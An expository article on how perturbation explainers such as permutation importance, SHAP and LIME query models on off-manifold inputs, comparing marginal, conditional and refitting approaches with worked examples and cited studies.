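# Off-manifold inputs in Shapley, ablation and permutation explanations

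## How perturbation explainers remove a feature, and what off-manifold means

Perturbation explainers explain a machine-learning model by changing its inputs or internal activations and measuring how the output changes. They include standard tools such as permutation importance, SHAP and LIME, as well as the ablation experiments researchers use to study the internals of neural networks. Many of the changed inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the explanation can reflect how the model extrapolates more than how it behaves in use.

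A medical model might have features (input variables) that include sex and pregnancy status. Permutation importance measures how much the model relies on pregnancy status by shuffling that column of the dataset, so that each patient receives the status of another patient picked at random, and recording how much the model's error rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, because the shuffle ignores sex, the procedure runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data has no examples of pregnant men from which the model could learn what to predict, but its predictions for them count towards the importance score like any others.

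*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) distinguishes artificial inputs that are unlikely, physically impossible or logically impossible. A criminal defendant with the lowest age and the most prior arrests on record is merely very unlikely. Mixing the features of different people can also produce impossible inputs, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, someone who finished high school before being born, or a resident of both Idaho and Los Angeles County.

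### Putting something in the feature's place

Off-manifold inputs arise because a trained model needs a value for every feature. A model fitted to age, income and postcode cannot run on age and postcode alone, so an analyst who wants to "remove" income has to replace it with another value or train a different model.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sets out what removing a feature involves. The model f takes a complete input x, but an explainer needs a rule that accepts any subset S of the features and returns an output that does not depend on the rest. In work on Shapley values, this rule is called a value function and written v(S). It should match the model's output when S contains every feature, but f does not determine its output for smaller sets, and different explainers define that output differently. A few do not fully remove the feature. For example, blurring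 part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so the output still depends on what the blur was supposed to hide.

Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods follow this pattern, and that three choices are enough to specify each of them:

- how the method removes features;
- which behaviour of the model it measures, such as a single prediction, the loss on that prediction, or the loss over a whole dataset;
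- how it summarises the results for each feature, given that d features have 2^d subsets and nobody can read that many numbers.

Permutation importance removes one feature at a time by replacing its values with values drawn from the same column, then measures the loss over the dataset. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose algorithm from the SHAP software, also draws replacements from the data, ignoring the values of the features it keeps. But it measures a single prediction and summarises the results with Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. For images, LIME fills regions with a default colour such as grey, measures the prediction, and fits a simple additive model to the results.

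The choices are independent of one another, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new explainers by recombining them. A defect in one way of removing features will therefore appear in every method that uses it. The removal rule determines what replaces the missing features, and the summary determines how many are missing at once, which is always one in permutation importance and anywhere from none to all in a Shapley calculation. The measured behaviour has no effect on which inputs the model receives.

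Most removal rules are variants of the four in the table. There, x_S stands for the values of the kept features, X for a random draw from the data, and E for an average.

| Replacement | What stands in for the missing features | Output for the kept set S |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The same chosen values r every time: zeros, column means, grey pixels | f(x_S, r) |
| Marginal | Values drawn from the data without regard to the kept features | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
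| Conditional | Values drawn from their distribution given the kept features | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |
| Refitting | Nothing; a new model f_S learns to predict from the kept features alone | f_S(x_S) |

Suppose the patient is a pregnant woman of 30 and the analyst removes the feature "sex". A fixed baseline of "male" always turns her into a pregnant man. Marginal replacement draws a value from all patients in the data, so if half of them are men, it turns her into a pregnant man about half the time. Conditional replacement draws only from pregnant 30-year-olds, so she remains a woman. Refitting trains a new model without the sex column, so it needs no replacement value.

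Marginal replacement methods differ in how much of the data's structure they preserve. KernelSHAP draws the missing features together, so they are consistent with one another even where they conflict with the kept ones. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier Shapley-based method, draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the links among the replacements. One version of the IME method also draws features separately, but uniformly over each feature's whole range, which gives rare values the same weight as common ones.

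Two of the four rules have several names in the literature. Marginal replacement is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The term "interventional" comes from the theory of causality. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the model as a device whose inputs an experimenter can set by hand. Setting one input leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, so averaging over that distribution is marginal replacement. Observing an input, by contrast, can change what one should expect the others to be. For example, observing that a patient is pregnant changes what one should expect the patient's sex to be. Marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, in the survey *Local Additive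 Feature Attribution*), and the features in most real datasets are not independent.

Conditional replacement is meant to avoid unrealistic inputs such as pregnant men, but it requires the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, which is usually unknown. With many features, or continuous ones, few or no rows of the data match the kept values exactly, so the analyst must estimate the distribution with another model. Refitting avoids unrealistic inputs but requires training a model for each subset of features, which means 1,024 models for ten features if the summary uses every subset. The resulting predictions also come from the refitted models rather than the model the analyst set out to explain.

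### What counts as off-manifold

The data distribution gives the probability of each possible input in the setting where the model works. Its support is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur. "Data manifold" is a geometrical name for much the same set, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain the geometry in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Suppose that a few hidden variables, d of them, generate all n features with little noise. The data then lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the n-dimensional space of conceivable inputs, and every real data point satisfies n − d equations that relate its features. A dataset of abalone, which records four weights and three lengths for each shellfish, nearly fits this description because the seven measurements are so strongly correlated that the data fill only a thin part of the space.

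Most writers use "manifold" more loosely. A table of yes-or-no answers has no smooth surface, so for such data "on the manifold" means only "in the region where real data lie" or "where real data are reasonably dense".

Frye and colleagues describe marginal replacement as splicing, which combines some feature values from one data point with the remaining values from another. In their example, the explainer keeps scattered pixels from one handwritten digit and fills in the rest from other digits, which produces a speckled image that is not a numeral. If the features were independent, a splice would follow the same distribution as the data. If the features have to satisfy certain equations, a splice will generally violate them. An explainer can also create an off-manifold input without splicing, for example by setting a block of pixels in a photograph to zero.

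At an off-manifold point, the model has to extrapolate, or predict with little or no training data nearby, and its output depends heavily on the type of model. Hooker and Mentch show this with two strongly correlated features, both uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that depends only on x1, plus a little noise. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such points. The data lie along the diagonal of the square, and near it the forest correctly learns that only x1 matters. In the empty corner where x1 is large and x2 is small, each tree returns an average of training outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest averages these predictions, and its output there varies with x2, even though x2 has no influence on the outcome. Shuffling one column scatters points over the whole square, including the empty corners.

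A linear regression can predict values far outside the range of the outcomes it was trained on, whereas a model that averages observed outcomes cannot. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston housing data, a standard set of 506 observations. It explained about 92% of the variance in held-out data, the best of their three models. For one house with a market value of $8,800, it predicted $6,000. But on some of the artificial inputs that SHAP used to explain that prediction, the model's output was far outside any plausible price, including one of about −$1 million. Their random forest, trained on the same data, had this problem much less. An accurate model can therefore produce absurd outputs on artificial inputs, though not every accurate model does, and accuracy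 on real data doesn't show which ones will.

Being off the manifold is a matter of degree. Mase and colleagues observe that in the same housing data, a district with many large lots and a high crime rate is improbable but not impossible. They add that algorithms exist for flagging out-of-distribution points, but there is no reliable way to determine exactly where the support of a distribution ends. The pregnant man is easy to classify only because everyone already knows the rule that example breaks. A finite sample alone can't show whether a missing combination is impossible or just hasn't occurred yet.

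### Faithful to the model, over which inputs

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does on a specified set of inputs. Every perturbation explainer runs the model on some distribution of inputs, called its query distribution, which may differ a good deal from the distribution of real data.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several gradient-based methods, all look for the simple model, usually a linear one, that best approximates the complicated model over some distribution of inputs around the case being explained. The methods differ only in that distribution and in how they measure the error of the approximation. Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem from this. Let D be the best available simple model's worst error over all possible inputs.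 However well an explanation fits over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its error somewhere reaches at least D. If the complicated model is itself linear, D is zero and the theorem sets no limit on how well an explanation can fit. Otherwise, it makes no sense to ask which explanation is best without first specifying the inputs it should cover.

Tests of faithfulness have the same dependence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break such tests into a distribution of comparison inputs, a rule for judging the model's response to each, and a rule for combining the judgements. These choices can change the result. Of two well-known tests for text models, "sufficiency" keeps only the words that an explanation picks out and checks that the prediction holds, while "comprehensiveness" deletes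 those words and checks that the prediction falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Calling an explanation faithful is shorthand for saying that it is faithful over a particular set of inputs. An analyst who wants to know how a model treats its actual patients needs one set, but someone who wants to know what function the program computes on any input may have good reason to want another.

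### Two models that agree on all real data

A small example makes it possible to follow these differences by hand. Let x1 and x2 be two binary features that are always equal: half of all data points are (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1). The target is y = x1. Two models predict it:

- f = x1
- g = 4·x1 − 3·x2

The distribution and the model f come from Janzing and colleagues, who used them to study a feature that the model ignores. The model g is built with Frye and colleagues' method for rewriting any model without changing its output on real data. The method takes an equation that all real data satisfy, here x1 − x2 = 0, and adds a multiple of its left-hand side to one of the model's inputs. Replacing x1 in f with x1 + 3·(x1 − x2) gives g. Other multiples give infinitely many more models that match f on real data.

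| Input (x1, x2) | Share of real data | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | −3 |

Both models are perfect on real data, so no test set drawn from the data distribution could distinguish them. They differ only at the two points that never occur, where g returns 4 and −3 although the target is always 0 or 1. The data do not support calling f correct and g wrong at those points, because a target defined as y = x2 would have produced the same dataset, and the right answer at (1, 0) would then be 0.

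Whether an explainer detects the difference between f and g depends on how it removes a feature. When x2 is removed from the real input (1, 1), marginal replacement draws a 0 or a 1 for x2 with equal probability, so half of its queries go to (1, 0), where f and g disagree. A fixed baseline of zero sends every query to (1, 0). Conditional replacement draws x2 given x1, and because x2 must equal x1, every query stays at (1, 1). Refitting trains a new model on x1 alone, which returns x1 whether the analyst began with f or g.

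## Why fit on synthetic inputs may say little about behaviour on real ones

The models f and g are a simple example of a general problem. Training fits a model to the targets in the training data, and testing checks the fit on more data from the same source. Neither step involves inputs that never occur, so a developer who ends up with g has as much evidence of success as one who ends up with f. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the term "underspecification" for this problem, in which many models can pass training and validation and still make different predictions away from the data.

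A model's behaviour away from the data then depends on something other than the data, such as the training procedure. Suppose a developer fits a linear model a·x1 + b·x2 to the two-feature data. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including those of f and g. Many training procedures add a small penalty on squared weights, which here makes a and b about 1/2 each. The model returns about 1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) only because of this penalty.

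Two models, f and g, that agree on all real data behave identically in use, but an explainer that runs them on other inputs can explain them differently. For the input (1, 1), removing x2 by marginal replacement leaves the average output of f at 1 but raises that of g to 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. The explainer therefore assigns x2 no effect in f and an effect of −1.5 in g. With conditional replacement, both averages stay at 1.

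### How much room the data leave

The construction that turned f into g changes a model's algebra but not its behaviour on real data, and it works whenever the data satisfy equations. With n features and d hidden variables there are n − d equations, and each can be applied to any of the n inputs. Frye and colleagues therefore conclude that every model belongs to an n(n − d)-dimensional family whose members are indistinguishable on real data. With 20 features and 5 hidden variables, the family has 300 dimensions.

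The equations hold exactly only if the data contain no noise. If x1 and x2 usually differ by about 0.01, then f and g differ by about 0.03 on typical data. A larger multiple of the difference between x1 and x2 would widen the gap between the models until it was detectable on a test set. The more tightly the features are related, the more two models can differ off the manifold without visibly differing on it.

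Frye and colleagues tested the argument on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its test accuracy was 85%, compared with about 76% for always guessing the more common answer. They then fine-tuned it to depend less on the entry for sex. The fine-tuned network had the same test accuracy and made the same prediction as the original on over 98.5% of the data. But its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the original's was not. Conditional Shapley values were similar for the two networks and gave sex a role in both.

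The two networks are not exactly equivalent, since 1.5% of the dataset is about 700 people. The zero correctly describes what happens if someone edits the sex entry and leaves everything else alone. It is misleading about whether the network's predictions depend on information about sex, because the network can get that information from correlated features. Frye and colleagues argue that two models that behave the same way on the data have the same gender bias, even if their formulas differ. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that developers can deliberately build models whose marginal explanations show no sign of a bias that governs the predictions on real inputs.

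The problem can also arise unintentionally. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". If an explainer removes pixels by turning them black, its explanation of a dog photograph will partly reflect this quirk.

Ordinary variation in training seems to be enough to change a model's explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares pairs of image classifiers that are close to the best achievable accuracy and predict the same class for the same image. Their explanations often highlighted markedly different pixels. This is only indirect evidence about off-manifold inputs, because two classifiers that choose the same class may still rely on different parts of a real image, and some of the explanation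 methods use gradients rather than removing pixels. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also holds predictions fixed, and links the remaining disagreement between explanations to the type of model.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put a limit on how far the explanations of two models can diverge. Let B be a number that neither model's output exceeds in size, let D be the largest difference between the two models on real data, and let Q be the share of the explainer's queries that land on the manifold. For any set of kept features, the outputs that the explainer assigns to the two models then differ by at most

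D·Q + 2B·(1 − Q).

For f and g with x2 removed from (1, 1), D is 0, Q is 1/2 and B is 4, so the limit is 4, while the actual difference is 1.5. As Q approaches zero, the limit approaches 2B, which holds for any two models with outputs between −B and B. Exact conditional replacement makes Q equal to 1, so the limit is D. Because D is the largest difference on real data, agreement on 98.5% of the census records would not by itself guarantee similar conditional explanations.

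In the same analysis, Lin and colleagues obtain a weaker guarantee for conditional replacement that similar inputs will receive similar explanations, because a small change to the input can change the distribution of the replacements as well as the model's output. The replacements can change especially fast when one feature is nearly a combination of the others, which is also when off-manifold inputs are most troublesome.

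### From error on queries to error on real data

Han and colleagues showed that methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model to a complicated one over a distribution of query inputs. A good fit on these queries is evidence of a good fit on real inputs only to the extent that the query distribution overlaps with the distribution of real inputs.

Write q(x) for the probability of an input among the queries and p(x) for its probability in real data. Let e(x) be the explanation's error at x, for example 1 if the simple model gives a different answer from the complicated one and 0 if it gives the same answer. The average error on real data is then

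Σ p(x)·e(x) = Σ [p(x)/q(x)]·q(x)·e(x) ≤ sup(p/q) × (average error on queries),

where sup(p/q) is the largest value that the ratio p(x)/q(x) takes. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, proved a family of bounds that has this one as its limiting case. They were studying predictors that developers train in one setting and use in another, such as a classifier of film reviews applied to travel reviews, but the mathematics is the same.

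Suppose that 2% of an explainer's queries follow the distribution of real data and the other 98% are inputs that never occur. Every real input is then 50 times as probable under the data distribution p as under the query distribution q, so sup(p/q) is 50. If the explanation is wrong on 1% of queries, then out of 10,000 queries, 200 are realistic and 100 are errors. All 100 errors could be among the realistic queries, which would make the explanation wrong on half of real inputs. They could also all be among the other 9,800, which would make it perfect on real inputs. If only 1% of queries were realistic, an explanation with the same 1% error rate could be wrong on every real input.

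An explanation that is wrong on 1% of the queries may be wrong on a larger share of real inputs, because minimising average error over the queries does not ensure that the errors are spread evenly. A simple model has few weights to adjust, so the fitting procedure will increase the error on the realistic 2% of queries whenever doing so reduces the total error on the other 98% by a larger amount.

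There is little room for a better general bound. Mansour and colleagues take two functions that disagree on a small share of one distribution, then construct another distribution that puts extra weight on the points of disagreement, where the error comes close to their upper bound. Another version of their bound replaces the largest value of the ratio p/q with its average over real data, which helps when the ratio is extreme only for a few rare inputs. In the 2% example, the ratio is 50 everywhere on real data, and this version is looser, allowing an error of 71% instead of 50%.

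The ratio can also be infinite. A zero baseline for x2 makes it infinite at (1, 1), because every query with x2 removed goes to an input that never occurs. Something similar happens if real data lie exactly on a thin surface and the explainer adds random noise in every direction, because the chance of landing on the surface is zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that when one distribution doesn't cover another, samples from the first can't give a reliable estimate of error on the second without further assumptions. Smoothness is one such assumption, because if the model and its explanation both change slowly, a small error near the surface implies a small error on it.

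Where the distributions overlap, an analyst can correct the average by giving each query a weight of p(x)/q(x). In the 2% example, only about 20 of 1,000 queries would count, each with a weight of 50, so the estimate would be very noisy. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes how the method generally needs more samples when the distributions are further apart. It is simpler to measure the explanation's error on held-out real inputs, which the analyst usually has. This works well for an explanation meant to cover a whole dataset, but an explanation of a single prediction may have few real inputs near it to test against.

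### Average-case and worst-case claims

The p/q bound concerns average error, but an explanation that holds for every possible input also holds for every real one, regardless of the data distribution. One example is a "sufficient reason" for a prediction, which is a set of features that, when fixed at their actual values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take.

A single unrealistic input can rule out a sufficient reason that holds on every real input. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) imagine a decision tree that classifies small images as 0 or 1. A certain set of pixels may guarantee the answer 0 on every real image of either digit. But if the remaining pixels show part of a cat, the tree may answer 1, and the set no longer counts as a sufficient reason. The same problem arises with the two-feature models. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of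 1 from f on all inputs, but from g only on real ones, because g returns 4 at (1, 0).

Amir and colleagues restrict the guarantee to realistic inputs by adding a second model that detects unrealistic ones. This makes the explanation much harder to compute. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous pixels efficiently (in polynomial time). Amir and colleagues show that the restricted version for their digit example is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the detector. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) instead looks for a simple set of features that makes the prediction very likely to hold under an estimated distribution of the data.

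A guarantee that holds for all possible inputs also holds for real ones, but a claim that something can happen for some possible input may not. For example, a "contrastive" explanation identifies features that can change the prediction when altered, and one successful alteration is enough to establish it. If the search covers all possible inputs, that alteration may produce an image that no one will ever submit. An analyst who hears that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to know whether the claim is a guarantee, an average or an example, and which inputs it covers.

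### The case for querying off the manifold

Defenders of off-manifold queries can reply that the deployed model is one definite function. At (1, 0), g returns 4, even though another model with the same accuracy would return 0. On this view, an explainer that gives f and g different explanations has found a real difference between two programs. Janzing and colleagues add a causal argument, that explaining a model means asking what happens when someone sets its inputs by hand. The difference also matters to developers choosing between the two models, and exact conditional explanations cannot help them choose because they are identical for f and g. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which concerns sets of models with similar predictions, holds that explanations should bring out the differences between such models.

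Off-manifold queries can also expose faults. The house price of about −$1 million that Borgonovo and colleagues found is worth reporting to whoever maintains that regression, since a simple lower limit on the output would prevent it. Some off-manifold inputs will also occur in practice. If a clerk ticks the wrong box, a hospital's records can list a man as pregnant, and the model will then make a prediction for him.

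Even without mistakes, real inputs drift away from the training data as populations and procedures change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally strong results on held-out data can behave very differently once deployed, and identifies this as a key reason machine learning often performs unexpectedly badly in practice. If x1 and x2 ever diverged, the choice between f and g would start to matter, and an analyst who had looked only at conditional explanations would have had no warning.

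The size of this effect varies. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real shifts between training and use, found little sign of it. Across the datasets, excluding two that measured shifted performance on small subgroups, the average standard deviation in performance was 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on unshifted data. *WILDS* suggests that this may be because it supplied training data from several settings and a shifted validation set for choosing models. Models with the same overall accuracy can also make their errors on different inputs, which these figures would not show.

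Drift affects on-manifold explanations too, because an analyst fits them to data that go out of date. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the faithfulness lost by explainers that describe a network's internal activations as combinations of learned patterns. The loss is at most proportional to the change in the activations' second moments, which are averages of their squares and products. The bound therefore allows a large loss after a large shift but doesn't imply one.

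In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a critique of research on explainable AI, Freiesleben and König (2023) accept that off-manifold queries give extra insight for debugging and robustness checks. But they object that models fitted to the same data, with similarly high test accuracy, disagree where they have to extrapolate. They argue that for most purposes, people want to know how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent.

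This objection is strong when someone uses an explanation to find out what a model has learned from its data, or what the data show about the world. If equally good models give different outputs at a point, the output there depends on the training procedure or on chance. The objection is much weaker when someone is auditing a particular model, because faults that arose by chance still matter to the audit.

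The usual explainers are not well suited to that audit, though. Splicing produces one kind of strange input, and real drift is unlikely to take that form. A hospital that opens a clinic for older patients will see new combinations of age and illness, but it still won't see pregnant men except through clerical errors. Explainers also average the results of their queries into one score per feature. The person fixing the house-price model needs to see the input that produced −$1 million, which these scores don't show.

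The right inputs depend on what the hospital wants to know. To learn whether predictions for its patients draw on information about sex, including information that other features carry, it needs realistic inputs and conditional replacement. To learn whether the model reads the sex field at all, or what a wrongly ticked box would do, it should change only that field, even if the resulting record describes a pregnant man. To learn how well the model will work at the new clinic, it should use records from similar clinics, because neither marginal nor conditional replacement from its present patients will supply them.

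The law sometimes helps to settle the choice of reference profile. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by Wells Fargo researchers, that finds these reasons by dividing the difference between an applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of features. In the bank's illustration, the profile is at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. A profile assembled one variable at a time may also combine values that no real borrower has, and the stated reasons for a refusal would then depend partly on how the model scores that combination.

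## Permutation importance and its replacements

Permutation importance is one of the oldest perturbation explainers and the easiest to analyse, because it changes only one feature at a time. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 together with random forests, and analysts now use it with every kind of model. The procedure for feature j has four steps:

1. Measure the trained model's average loss on N data points with known outcomes.
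2. Shuffle column j, so that each data point keeps its other values but receives the value of feature j from another point picked at random.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled data, without retraining it, and measure the average loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.

As a formula, the importance of feature j is

VI_j = (1/N) Σ [L(y_i, f(x_i^π)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))],

where L is the loss, y_i is the true outcome for data point i, and x_i^π is that data point with its shuffled value of feature j. Breiman's original version, which Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, write out in full, works tree by tree. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the data, so there are always some points that it has not seen. Breiman shuffled the feature among those points, measured the fall in the tree's accuracy, and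 averaged over all the trees.

The two earlier models, f = x1 and g = 4·x1 − 3·x2, agree on all real data and both start with a loss of zero. Shuffling x1 changes its value in half the data points. Each changed point is either (1, 0), where g returns 4 although the target is 0, or (0, 1), where g returns −3 although the target is 1. The squared error is 16 in both cases, so the importance of x1 in g is 8. The same calculation gives 4.5 for x2 in g, 0.5 for x1 in f, and 0 for x2 in f. The score of 8 comes from g's errors at inputs that never occur. It can't be the value of the information in x1, because always guessing 1/2, without knowing either feature, would give a loss of only 0.25.

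### Why correlated features score too high

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data for which they knew the truth. Each data point had ten features, all uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome was

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise,

with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the noise. In one setting all the features were independent. In the other, x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, which Hooker and Mentch produced with a Gaussian copula, a device that ties variables together without changing their individual distributions. They drew 2,000 observations, fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 runs.

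With independent features, all three models ranked the features by coefficient. When x1 and x2 were correlated, only the linear regression kept the right order. The forest and the neural network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

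Shuffling x1 or x2 sends many points into the empty corners, where a forest's trees again average outcomes from one end of the data or the other. Neural networks' predictions there instead vary arbitrarily from network to network. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data in which only x1 mattered, the networks' predictions differed much more away from the data than near it. Permutation importance counts this arbitrary variation as an effect of the feature.

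The coefficients of a linear regression determine its predictions everywhere, and the true relationship in this simulation was also linear. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, describe extrapolation as straightforward in parametric models, which have a fixed set of coefficients, and challenging in nonparametric ones. But even a parametric model needs data that determine its coefficients precisely. With 2,000 observations and so little noise, the standard error of x1's coefficient is only about 0.02 despite the correlation. The Boston housing regression that predicted a price of −$1 million had interaction terms for pairs of its 13 features and only about 400 training observations. The model g is also linear, but its data do not determine its coefficients.

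Borgonovo and colleagues reran the simulation with their own software. Their forest again inflated the scores of x1 and x2, but their neural network gave both features scores close to the values for independent features. Whether a neural network inflates the scores therefore seems to depend on how it was trained, while the result for forests is more robust.

Part of the inflation in forests comes from how trees choose their splits, not from off-manifold inputs. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) explains this with an outcome that contains 2·a + 2·b, where a and b are nearly equal. A tree splits on one feature at a time, and either feature alone looks as if it had a coefficient of 4, so trees split on a and b early and often. Strobl and colleagues counted the splits in their own forests and found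 that a feature with no effect of its own, but correlated with influential features, could be chosen for the first split more often than an influential independent feature. The forest then relies on that feature, so changing the shuffling will not remove this part of its score.

Partial dependence plots, a popular way to show a feature's effect, have the same fault. To draw one for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 20 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 21, and so on, so some 20-year-olds get the medical history of an 80-year-old. A variant draws a separate curve for each patient. Hooker and Mentch found that these curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere. Averaging only the parts of the curves that are well supported by data would not solve the problem, because different patients would then contribute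 at different ages, and the plot would include the effects of whatever else distinguishes them.

### Shuffling among similar cases

Ordinary shuffling breaks the feature's links with both the outcome and the other features. Strobl and colleagues point out that it therefore tests whether the feature is independent of both. A high score may reflect only a correlation between features, which is seldom what the analyst wants to measure. They proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among data points with similar values of the other features. For example, it would shuffle pregnancy status separately among women and among men.

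Because exact matches are rare, Strobl and colleagues take the groups from the forest. Each tree already divides the data at cutpoints such as age 40. For each tree, the procedure uses the cutpoints of the features being held fixed to divide the whole feature space into a grid, shuffles feature j within each cell, and measures the fall in accuracy. The final score is the average fall over all trees. The analyst can hold every other feature fixed, or only those whose correlation with feature j exceeds a threshold.

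Strobl and colleagues tested conditional permutation on twelve simulated features, the first four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. The features x1 and x2 had coefficients of 5, and the independent features x5 and x6 had coefficients of −5. Ordinary permutation greatly overrated the correlated features. Conditional permutation gave x1 and x2 almost the same scores as x5 and x6, though it still somewhat overrated correlated features with small or zero coefficients.

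Exact conditioning would not produce this near-equality. Once the other three correlated features are known, only about 13% of the variance of x1 remains, so on the true function its score should be roughly an eighth of x5's. The grid was probably coarse enough for the shuffle to break much of the correlation. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, grew larger trees, which produce a finer grid. In most of their settings, the conditional scores of the influential independent features were higher than those of the influential correlated ones, and varied widely from run to run. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, therefore treat the threshold as a setting that moves the score between a marginal and a conditional measure, so two analysts who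 both report "conditional importance" for the same forest may have measured rather different things.

Another way to condition, which works with any model, is to train a regression to predict feature j from the other features, then shuffle its residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. Each data point's new value is its own predicted value plus the residual of another point. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that with enough data this samples from the right conditional distribution, provided that the regression is accurate and each feature equals a function of the others plus independent noise. Jointly normal features meet the second condition.

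Permuting residuals can produce impossible records when the feature is pregnancy status. A good regression on sex and age predicts 0 for every man and perhaps 0.1 for a woman of 30, so a pregnant woman of that age has a residual of 0.9. If a man receives her residual, his pregnancy status becomes 0.9, when the only possible value for him is 0.

Borgonovo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with two uniform features correlated at 0.95. Shuffling the residuals put some points outside the range of the data. To avoid this, they use the ranks of each feature's values to convert it to a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back. The result has the right distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another.

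On the Boston housing regression, the most important feature under ordinary permutation was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220. The variance of house prices in the same units is only 84, so the shuffled regression did much worse than predicting the average price for every house. With the corrected shuffle, the zoning score fell to 0.72, and property tax and highway access became the most important features. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a second restricted method, which still gave zoning a score of 54. Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee, so the gap between 0.72 and 54 shows how much a conditional score can depend on how the analyst generates the replacements.

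That second method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, used knockoffs to build an importance score called conditional predictive impact. The score is the model's average loss when a feature is replaced by its knockoff, minus its average loss on the original data. (The literature abbreviates both this score and conditional permutation importance to CPI.) The method needs no retraining and works with any model and loss function, but knockoffs are hard to generate. Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient procedure can generate them for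 every distribution, so every practical generator has to assume something about the data.

### Refitting without the feature

Analysts can avoid artificial inputs altogether by training a second model without feature j. The score is then

(1/N) Σ [L(y_i, f_−j(x_i without feature j)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))],

where f_−j is the new model. Statisticians know this as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

Permute-and-refit is a similar method. The analyst shuffles column j in the training data, trains a new model, and compares its loss on real data with the original model's. Shuffling turns the column into noise, which the new model should learn to ignore. Both models have the same number of features, which makes the statistical comparison between them fairer. The shuffled training data include pregnant men, but the new model learns from those rows with their real outcomes, so it does not have to extrapolate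 to them.

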